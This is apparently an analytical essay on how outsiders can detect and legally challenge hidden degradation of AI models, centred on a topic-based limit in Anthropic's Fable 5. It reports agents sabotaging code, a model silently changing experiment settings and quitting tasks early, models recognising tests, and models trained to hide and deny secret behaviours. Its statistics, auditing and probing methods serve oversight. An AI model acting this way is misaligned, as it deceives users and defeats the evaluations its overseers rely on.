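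Once a conversation had reached the wrong server, its later messages tended to go there too, so some users had constant trouble while others had none. Users would expect the same pattern if Anthropic were targeting particular customers. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could read. Even with the server logs, the company took until early September to correct the routing. The initial share of affected requests was about 27 times the 0.03% Anthropic later expected for Fable 5's hidden limit.

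Complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code. In *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, Nolan (2026) reported in mid-April that some of Anthropic's most prolific users thought the model had declined. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Later that month Anthropic published another postmortem, in which it again named three causes.

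On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten waiting times. On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to be brief, which hurt Claude's coding. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all of them by 20 April.

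*Anthropic denies intentional slowdown of Claude Code* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that Anthropic insisted it had never intentionally reduced the tool's capabilities. However, two of the three changes were deliberate, and lower effort means the model reasons less about each answer. The denial is fair only if "intentionally" means "with the aim of making the work worse". A user who sees a worse answer can't tell whether Anthropic had that aim.

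Some of the evidence from that spring was also wrong. The testing platform BridgeBench reported that accuracy fell from 83.3% to 68.3%. Tech Defused's *Anthropic pushes back on claims of Claude degradation as user complaints mount* reports researcher Paul Calcraft's warning that the two runs had used different tasks, and that scores on comparable tasks had moved only modestly. A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a drop of that size. For example, a model that passes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones would score 83.3% if about five sixths of the tasks were easy, and 68.3% if slightly under half were.

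Users had also noticed a setting that removed Claude's reasoning from the display, and took it as evidence of a decline. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the setting changed only the interface, so they had misunderstood it. But he also confirmed a real change to the default effort, which was now medium.

Breunig offers an explanation for the November complaints that doesn't involve a server fault. While he was running experiments, Claude would treat an offhand remark as an instruction and change many variables in the next run without telling him. He then had to find the changes and repeat the work. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely fixed this. He had seen the same problem with GPT and GLM models, and with models that had their guardrails removed, so Anthropic's views on AI development can't be the whole explanation. This is one person's experience, but it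 fits Astropulse's complaint rather well.

A model might also sabotage work without any instruction from its developer. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of frontier models that sabotaged code while acting as autonomous agents. Customers could correctly detect such sabotage but wrongly conclude that the developer was responsible.

Finally, a model can stop before it finishes a task. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) lists this, along with the hidden limit of June and the disclosed one of November, as something that could have ended a user's run. In Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, the model quit before its first experiment in 63% of medium-difficulty research sessions. At that rate, anyone who ran five such sessions would have a better than 99% chance of seeing this at least once. Users could therefore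 easily confirm that the model quits early, but no number of further sessions would show whether the training limit had caused it.

### How many requests a test needs

Sampling ordinary traffic is a poor way to find a limit that affects 0.03% of requests. An inspector's 10,000 random requests would trigger it three times on average, and the chance that they missed it altogether is:

(1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05

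A tester who gets three weakened answers may not notice them. Suppose a model normally passes 70% of tasks and the limit makes every affected answer useless. The overall pass rate would then fall by 0.021 percentage points. To detect that drop with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the tester would need about 75 million requests with the limit and another 75 million without it.

Even a large group of testers might include nobody affected by the limit. If the limit reached one organisation in a thousand, the upper end of the estimate that Willison preserved, a survey would need about 3,000 randomly chosen organisations for a 95% chance of including even one affected organisation.

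Choosing the right topic makes the problem manageable. Suppose the engineer with the stalled training run suspects that Claude has become worse at distributed training, and that its pass rate has dropped from 70% to 60%. By the same formula that governs an attacker trying to recognise weakened answers, the engineer needs:

n ≈ 7.8 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 350 tasks in each group

A research group could manage that if a computer can score the tasks. If the drop were only 5 points, the group would need about four times as many. Astropulse had one training run from each model, and Arbus objected that the comparison wasn't even side by side, because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. One wrong setting early in a project can produce even a sixfold difference in training steps.

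The number of people testing also matters. If a thousand users each ran a valid test of an unchanged model at the 5% level, about 25 of them would find a significant decline by chance. Another 25 or so would find an improvement, but few of them would post about it.

A drop on one topic also has to be compared with other models' drops, because machine-learning research is hard for every model. Suppose, using invented figures, that Claude passes 70% of ordinary programming tasks and 55% of machine-learning tasks, while a rival passes 68% and 62%. Claude drops 15 points on the harder subject and the rival drops 6, so the 9-point difference would be due to something particular to Claude. Detecting a difference like this would take nearly 900 tasks in each of the four groups, or about 3,500 in total.

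On 27 November, Breunig wrote that he had not yet seen full records of the disputed sessions or an experiment others could repeat. He did point to a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 ranked below GLM-5.3, another company's model. The ranking is decent evidence of a weakness in an area where Anthropic had announced one, but it is not evidence that Claude was planting errors in people's code.

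### What a matched version adds

The best comparison is between two versions of a model that differ only in the safeguard, and Mythos 5 and Fable 5 come close to this. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts.

If the safeguards changed nothing in the other attempts, the whole gap of 3.7 points came from that flagged fifth. Opus 4.8 must then have scored about 18 points lower on those attempts than Mythos 5 would have:

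3.7 / 0.209 ≈ 17.7

Testers need far fewer attempts if they know which ones were flagged. A tester who had only the two overall scores would need about 1,350 attempts per model to be fairly sure of detecting the 3.7-point gap. If Mythos 5 also scored 88% on the flagged attempts, comparing only those would take about 80 flagged attempts per model, which Fable 5 would produce in roughly 380 total attempts. Benchmarks repeat the same tasks, so attempts aren't fully independent and the real numbers would differ somewhat. If Anthropic had weakened these answers silently, outsiders would have seen a model that scored 84.3% and had no reason to suspect that it could do better.

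Even when fallbacks were visible, outside evaluators had to account for them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event, so testers who wanted only Fable 5's answers had to search the logs and remove those from Opus 4.8. Through the API they got a refusal, which they could count as a failure or retry on Opus 4.8. Some chose a "pure" score for Fable 5 and others a "practical" score for the product as customers would find it, so two honest testers could publish different scores for the same model.

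None of them could run the matched comparison, because Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 to the public. Organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical work can now apply for Mythos 5.2, but it has the same training limit as Fable 5.2 and the same fallback to Opus 5 on AI development, so comparing the two models would not reveal either restriction.

Comparing a suitable pair of versions can separate a safeguard from many ordinary faults. If the tester sends each task to both versions at about the same time, in random order, a server problem will usually affect both alike. A lasting gap on one topic then points to something the developer did to one version. The developer may still have misconfigured the safeguard by mistake, so the tester would know where the gap came from but not whether anyone intended it.

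### Differential probing

Without a matched version, outsiders can keep the model the same and vary the request. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) proposes a systematic way to do this. "Defeat device" is car regulators' term for devices like Volkswagen's, which cut emissions only during tests.

Ferrara's definition for AI has three conditions. Some property of the input must differ between evaluation and ordinary use. The model's behaviour must change with that property, without the model or its operator declaring it. And the change must make the model perform better on the test's stated criterion than it does in ordinary use. The definition doesn't require intent, so it covers a model that learned the behaviour in training as well as one whose developer built it in.

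Fable 5's original limit, which depended on the subject of a request, is hard to classify. It would count as hidden degradation only if that subject came up less often in tests than in real work, because benchmarks would then have overstated the performance some customers received. Whether the change was undeclared depends on whether publishing a policy counts as declaring it.

To look for a defeat device, a tester keeps the task fixed and varies five features of the request separately:

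- its wording and format, such as whether it looks like a multiple-choice exam
- information outside the question, such as the system prompt or the route by which it reaches the model
- who seems to be asking
- how closely the inputs as a whole resemble a known benchmark
- signs that someone is monitoring or assessing the model

The method produces five numbers, each measuring how much the model's behaviour changes with one feature. A model with no hidden switch should show small changes on all five. A large change on one feature and small changes on the rest would suggest that a hidden switch responds to that feature. The method works through a public API, so it doesn't require the developer's cooperation.

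The engineer could adapt this test to a limit on a topic. They could ask Claude about the stalled run, with several thousand chips waiting for one another, once as a language-model training problem and once as a climate-simulation problem. If Claude consistently diagnosed the simulation better across such pairs, the subject would be a plausible trigger. But it is hard to change the subject without changing the task, because language-model training has its own software and typical faults. A model might also simply know more about one field than the other. Running the same pairs on a rival model would help correct for these differences.

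Making five comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each has a 5% chance of one and the five are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%. A tester who tightened the threshold to 1% for each comparison would need about 525 tasks per group to detect a fall from 70% to 60%, or a little over 3,100 tasks across one unaltered group and five altered ones.

Ferrara proposes this as research and reports no test of it. He acknowledges that it would miss a switch that responds to some sixth feature, and that it can't reveal the mechanism behind a change. It could also fail if the model recognises the probes. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The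 figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. Anthropic gave little indication of the direction or size of the effect, so a tester who found no degradation could not be sure that the result applied to ordinary work.

### Practising on models with known secrets

Researchers can test an auditing method on models whose hidden behaviours they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such language models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess when asked directly. This is another reason to distrust self-reports, since developers can train a model to deny a behaviour as well as to apologise.

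The researchers then gave an AI investigator various sets of tools and counted how often it identified a model's hidden behavior. The most effective tools used other models to write many different prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examine a model's internal activations helped in some cases, but the investigator did best with tools that needed only the model's answers. This is encouraging for outsiders, who usually have access only to those answers.

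Some tools performed well when the researchers tested them alone but did not help the investigator, presumably because it also had to choose where to use them and interpret the results. The training method also mattered a great deal. Models that learned their behaviour from examples were harder to catch than those that learned it from invented documents, and stronger training against confession made them harder still.

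*AuditBench* gives auditors something the November accusers lacked, a set of cases with known answers. It applies less directly to Fable 5's original limit, because its hidden behaviours are in the models' weights, where an investigator can keep looking for them, whereas a runtime change might apply only to one subject or one customer. And since all 56 models have hidden behaviours, an investigator's success in finding them doesn't show how often the same investigator would wrongly accuse a model that has none.

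### Gap, cause and intent

| Evidence | Can it establish a gap in quality? | Can it establish the cause? |
|---|---|---|
| A model's confession | No | No, though it may point to an overlooked instruction |
| A rival model's audit | Only after a person checks the defects it reports | No |
| Repeated tests on one topic | Yes, with several hundred tasks or more | No |
| A matched version | Yes | It can trace the gap to whatever differs between the versions |
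| Differential probing | Possibly; untested | It might identify the trigger |
| The developer's logs and change history | Yes, if someone can judge the answers | Usually |

None of these establishes intent on its own. The change history comes closest, since it can show that somebody switched on a rule named after a topic, but not why. Anthropic had described June's hidden limit in writing, which is how the public learned it was deliberate.

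The Volkswagen case took a similar course. Ferrara recalls that researchers at West Virginia University first documented the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. For more than a year, Volkswagen attributed it to technical problems and unusual driving conditions, both plausible causes. The company admitted to the software only after American regulators said they would not approve its diesel cars for the following year without a proper explanation.

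## How law treats declared and hidden limits

American regulators had that leverage over Volkswagen because a manufacturer can't sell a new car in the United States until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has certified its emissions. Anthropic didn't need such a certificate to release Fable 5. Anyone who objects to a hidden limit in an AI model has to rely on other laws, mostly about advertising, government purchasing and catastrophic risk. Under these laws, a company may have a duty to disclose a limit, or may be able to impose one lawfully by announcing it.

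### Emission controls that manufacturers must list

A car's software constantly adjusts its emission controls. Under the EPA's regulations, any part of the design that senses temperature, speed, gear or another condition in order to adjust those controls is an auxiliary emission control device. Such devices are common and mostly legal. One becomes a defeat device if it "reduces the effectiveness of the emission control system" in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, unless one of four exceptions applies:

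- The official emissions test substantially includes those conditions.
- The vehicle needs the device for protection against damage or accident.
- The device does no more than starting the engine requires.
- The vehicle is an emergency vehicle that might otherwise lose power on a call.

A manufacturer applying for a certificate must list every auxiliary device and state what it senses and controls. If a device makes the emission controls less effective, the manufacturer must also justify it in detail and explain why it isn't a defeat device. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of leaving at least eight devices out of its applications for about 104,000 diesel vehicles. The agency treated the omissions themselves as violations while it was still investigating whether any of the eight was a defeat device.

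Volkswagen broke both rules. Its software tracked the steering, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the pattern of a laboratory test, the car ran its emission controls fully. On the road it emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen left the software out of its applications. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Emissions law requires disclosure to the regulator, but disclosing the software would not have made it legal, because none of the exceptions covers a device whose purpose is to pass the test.

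Software can be a defeat device under the EPA's definition, or the European Union's almost identical one, without recognising a test. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that Volkswagen software was a defeat device even though it responded to the outside temperature. The software kept emissions within the legal limit only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius. Fable 5's original safeguard responded to the subject of a request, so it resembles the temperature software more than the software that recognised tests.

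### Ferrara's definition for AI

Ferrara borrows the term "defeat device" partly because it has a fifty-year history of regulation and enforcement. But the AI version is based on the car software that recognised emissions tests, so it covers only models that behave differently in tests than in ordinary use.

Let M be the model and φ the test's stated measure of success. Let π be a property that an input either has (π = 1) or lacks (π = 0). "Eval" refers to the inputs in the test and "deploy" to those in ordinary use. In symbols, the model has a defeat device if some property π meets all three of Ferrara's conditions:

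1. P_eval(π) ≠ P_deploy(π)
2. M(· | π = 1) ≠ M(· | π = 0), and neither the model nor its operators declare π as a trigger
3. E_eval[φ(M)] − E_deploy[φ(M)] ≥ Δ > 0

Δ is the smallest amount by which the model's average result must be better in the test than in ordinary use.

In one of Ferrara's examples, from April 2025, Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. The model briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different model to the public as Llama-4 Maverick. The property π was whether a query came through LMArena. LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons and tightening its rules. The word "Experimental" was arguably a declaration, though it gave readers very little information.

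### A safeguard declared on paper and invisible in use

For Fable 5's original safeguard, π is 1 when the classifier flags a request as frontier AI development. The first condition is easy to meet, because a benchmark will rarely contain exactly the same share of such requests as real traffic.

Whether the safeguard meets the third condition depends on whose ordinary use one has in mind. Suppose a full-strength answer succeeds with probability a and a weakened one with probability b. If the classifier flags a share p of requests, the average success rate is a − p(a − b). With tasks that are otherwise equally hard, the test therefore overstates performance by:

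gap = (p_deploy − p_eval) × (a − b)

Suppose a is 70%, weakened answers are useless, and the test is a general programming benchmark with no flagged requests. Across all customers, 0.03% of traffic is flagged, so the benchmark overstates performance by about 0.02 percentage points. For an AI lab with 30% of its requests flagged, it overstates performance by 21 points. If every task in the test were flagged, Fable 5 would do worse on it than in ordinary use, and the safeguard would fail the condition.

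The remaining question is concealment. Ferrara accepts a declaration by the operators without specifying where they must make it or who must see it. Anthropic named the topic in section 1.5 of the system card, so the definition, read literally, excludes the original safeguard, even if an AI lab lost a great deal of performance.

Ferrara's list of borderline cases also excludes an "honest safety filter", which declares its trigger and refuses visibly. Anthropic's safeguard declared its trigger but did not refuse visibly, so it falls between the cases Ferrara had in mind.

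The critics who called the limit covert were thinking of the customer. Ferrara is mainly concerned with people who rely on test scores, and a tester who had read section 1.5 would know that a general benchmark score was little guide to the model's performance on AI development. The engineer with the stalled training run was relying on a particular answer, and could not have learned from that section that the answer was weakened. The definition could cover the engineer if a trigger counted as declared only when the people relying on the model learned that it had applied to them.

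The second condition also needs to be more precise for limits that depend on a topic. Any model writes differently about chips and poetry, so a difference in output between two subjects is not evidence of a limit. The comparison should be between answers to the same request with and without the safeguard.

These details would matter if lawmakers followed Ferrara's proposals, which include testing in real use, a right for third parties to bring cases, and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for devices that a company builds deliberately. With the definition as it stands, a company might avoid all of this by disclosing the limit in one sentence of a 319-page document. Under rules like the EPA's, a company that disclosed a limit would also have to justify it, and only a few justifications would be acceptable.

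### Apple's slowed iPhones

Consumer law can apply to a hidden limit even if no test is involved. In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update, iOS 10.2.1, to stop phones with worn batteries from shutting down without warning. The update did this partly by slowing the processor when demand was high. Apple later added a line about better power management to the release notes without mentioning that phones might slow down. In December, John Poole, who makes the benchmarking app Geekbench, published scores showing that many phones of the same model clustered at a few reduced speeds. Apple confirmed the practice within days. It apologised, cut the price of a replacement battery from $79 to $29, and later let owners turn the slowdown off.

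In February 2020, France's consumer protection authority announced a €25 million fine against Apple for a misleading commercial practice by omission, because the company had not told owners that updates could slow their phones. Italy's competition authority had already fined the company €10 million. In November 2020, Apple agreed to pay $113 million to settle with more than 30 US states, without admitting wrongdoing.

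Preventing sudden shutdowns was a reasonable purpose, but it did not excuse not telling owners about the slowdown. An owner who knew why the phone was slow could have bought a new battery instead of a new phone.

Apple's settlement with the states required both kinds of disclosure that Fable 5's critics later argued about. Apple had to explain battery performance and power management on its website and in update notes, which is roughly a published policy, and in the phone's interface, where the affected owner would see it. In 2019, Apple had given the UK's competition authority a similar undertaking to tell owners if a future update would materially change how it managed their phones' performance.

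EU law has since required companies to explain clearly any change they make to a consumer's digital service during the contract, if the change goes beyond what is necessary to keep the service working as agreed. The consumer can cancel if the change does more than minor harm. This rule fits OpenAI's unannounced cut to thinking times in January 2026 better than it fits Fable 5's hidden limit, which was there from the first day.

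### The lawsuits over Claude subscriptions

Subscribers to Anthropic's Claude Pro and Max plans, which cost $20 to $200 a month, are suing the company in a federal court in California. They accuse it of wrongfully degrading the plans between 4 March and 6 May 2026. The case, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*, combines several complaints and was still pending in mid-November, according to Panin (2026) in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*. Panin runs an AI computing company and urges businesses to stop renting models, so he has a stake in the subject.

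Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) summarises a complaint by a subscriber, Isabelo Pascual, that covers the same dates and is probably part of the case. Pascual alleges that from 26 March customers used up their allowances faster during busy weekday hours, while faults in Claude Code weakened its reasoning and wasted more of what they had paid for. Anthropic dropped the busy-hours rule and raised the limits on 6 May but, according to the complaint, refunded nobody for the earlier weeks. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, 2026) likewise describes a claim that combines reduced access with "backend decisions" that made Claude worse.

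The period ends about five weeks before Fable 5's release, so this case doesn't cover the hidden limit. It could still show whether customers can recover money for a loss of quality they couldn't see at the time. Nolan reported three causes of that loss, of which two were deliberate changes and one was a bug. Customers would not necessarily have to prove sabotage, because a claim for breach of contract depends on what Anthropic promised and delivered, whatever its motive.

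The promise is hard to identify because a subscription normally gives access to a model without guaranteeing how well it reasons. Fortune (2026) observed that Anthropic, more than its competitors, had built its brand on transparency, but a reputation is not a contract term. Anthropic's public statement that it does not degrade its models to cope with demand is more specific. Anthropic could reply that it lowered the default reasoning effort to shorten waiting times, which is not quite the same as degrading a model to cope with demand.

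*Kahn v. Anthropic* is a better guide to how a court might treat a disclosure that few customers read. Anthropic advertised its Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro. That was true of each five-hour session, but the plans also had weekly limits, which did not rise in proportion. The plaintiffs calculated that, for one model, Max subscribers got 3.5 or 6 times as much weekly usage as Pro subscribers.

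Anthropic pointed out that its website disclosed the weekly limits, and an asterisk followed the claim on a main sales page. In his 6 November decision, Judge Alex Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading" (Justia, *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*). NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that he thought the disclosures were too far removed from the main sales pages to justify ending the case at this stage. He let the claims for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract proceed, and dismissed some others, which the plaintiffs may amend.

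By the same reasoning, section 1.5 of the system card might not have protected Anthropic from a claim about its launch post, which discussed three safeguards and omitted the fourth. The comparison is inexact because Tse was deciding whether the plaintiffs had a plausible case, not whether Anthropic had misled anyone, and because "5x" is a more concrete promise than anything in the launch post. The closest equivalent there is the claim that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback. A plaintiff would still have to show some personal loss.

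The engineer would face another obstacle because the California statute behind the deceptive advertising claim protects people who buy for personal use. Tse held that Kahn had not given enough detail to show he was such a buyer, and someone debugging a company's training run plainly isn't one. The engineer would have to rely on contract or misrepresentation claims, and business software contracts usually disclaim most promises about quality.

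If such a claim survived, though, the engineer could demand evidence. A court can order a company to hand over logs, settings and internal messages, which customers can't get by testing the model. A lawsuit might therefore establish that Anthropic had restricted a particular answer, and why.

### Ideological neutrality in federal purchases

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers large language models that federal agencies buy. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A vendor can therefore build in a slant if it discloses the slant where users can readily find it.

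The order lets vendors meet this requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. It tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practical. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a document such as a system card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs.

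If a federal agency had been using Grok under such a contract, xAI's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump would have been a good example of what the order prohibits. The order applies much less clearly to Fable 5's limit on AI development, because advice on distributed training isn't partisan. The order's second principle requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and a deliberately poor answer might violate it. But the principle doesn't mention effort or completeness, and a weak answer can consist entirely of true statements. If a vendor does violate the order, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the system, but other customers gain no rights.

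### False statements under California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that train the largest models from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage it. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and not mislead people about whether they follow it. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A federal executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers too burdensome, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

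SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or a model escaping control. Giving a customer a worse answer about a training run falls far short of this definition. A company would be in much more legal trouble if it weakened a model for a bioweapons test and then published the low score as evidence of safety. The law therefore covers some developer sandbagging that misleads the public, but not the ordinary covert degradation of a customer's answers.

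It could also apply if Anthropic held back Fable 5.2's research skills to stay below a threshold in its safety policy, as some suspect. The weakening itself would probably be lawful. The attorney general would need to show that Anthropic made a misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, but Anthropic announced the limit and then reported that it had met the threshold.

A less prominent part of SB 53 comes closer to covering a hidden topic limit. It requires a company releasing a new frontier model to publish a report that includes "any generally applicable restrictions or conditions on uses" of the model. A safeguard that worsens every flagged answer about AI development looks like such a restriction, although a company could argue that the phrase refers to what customers may do, not to how well the model helps them. The company must publish the report "clearly and conspicuously",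 and page 13 of a long system card may not qualify. Even on the strictest reading, this part of the law would require Anthropic to publish its policy, but not to tell the engineer which answer it had weakened.

### Evaluation and documentation in the EU

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce those duties, including through fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic withdrew the hidden limit about seven weeks before the Commission gained that power.

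A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 describes how companies can comply. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed it. Under the code, developers of the most capable models agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each one, including the system prompt and a specification "listing topics on which the model is intended to refuse instructions". Fable 5's first safeguard didn't refuse anything, so Anthropic could have left the safeguard's topic off that list without violating the code's literal wording. The report must also describe the safety measures the company relies on, which would include the safeguard if Anthropic treated it as protection against one of the code's systemic risks, such as loss of control. However, the full report goes only to the regulator, and the public gets at most a summary.

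Under the code, companies evaluating a model must also try to bring out its full abilities and minimise the risk of sandbagging. Evaluators should have access to the version with "the fewest safety mitigations implemented", such as a helpful-only model. After release, outside evaluators should also get the most capable version on the market. With both versions, they could run the matched comparison that ordinary customers can't.

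In practice they might never run it. The code provides this access for studying systemic risks, and an evaluator testing whether a model will help with bioweapons has no particular reason to check whether customers get good advice on chips. A company can also skip outside evaluation before release if it can't find qualified evaluators, or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

The AI Act contains a duty that fits Fable 5 better than anything in the code. Developers must give businesses that build products on their models enough documentation for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of those models. A company selling a tool for machine-learning engineers would want to know that Fable 5 secretly gave weaker help with distributed training, and it could complain to the AI Office if the documentation omitted this. Anthropic would reply that the system card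 disclosed it. The engineer's employer would have no such right if it only used Claude internally.

| Law | What disclosure does for the company | Would it reach Fable 5's original limit? |
|---|---|---|
| US emissions rules | A duty towards the regulator, but no defence | No; they cover only vehicles and engines |
| Consumer protection | A duty if silence would mislead; a defence if customers are likely to see the disclosure | Possibly, for personal subscribers |
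| US purchasing order | A defence for ideological judgments | Probably not |
| SB 53 | A duty to publish general restrictions | Probably, but a system card may be enough |
| EU AI Act and code | A duty towards the regulator and businesses building on the model | Probably, but a system card may satisfy the duty to those businesses |

None of the AI rules clearly requires a message on each restricted answer. A business that wants one can try to put it in the contract. Panin advises companies to demand notice before a provider alters reasoning effort or the systems that handle their requests, and a clause about topic restrictions could work the same way. A large customer might get Anthropic to agree to such a clause, but an engineer at a small start-up will probably have to accept the standard terms.
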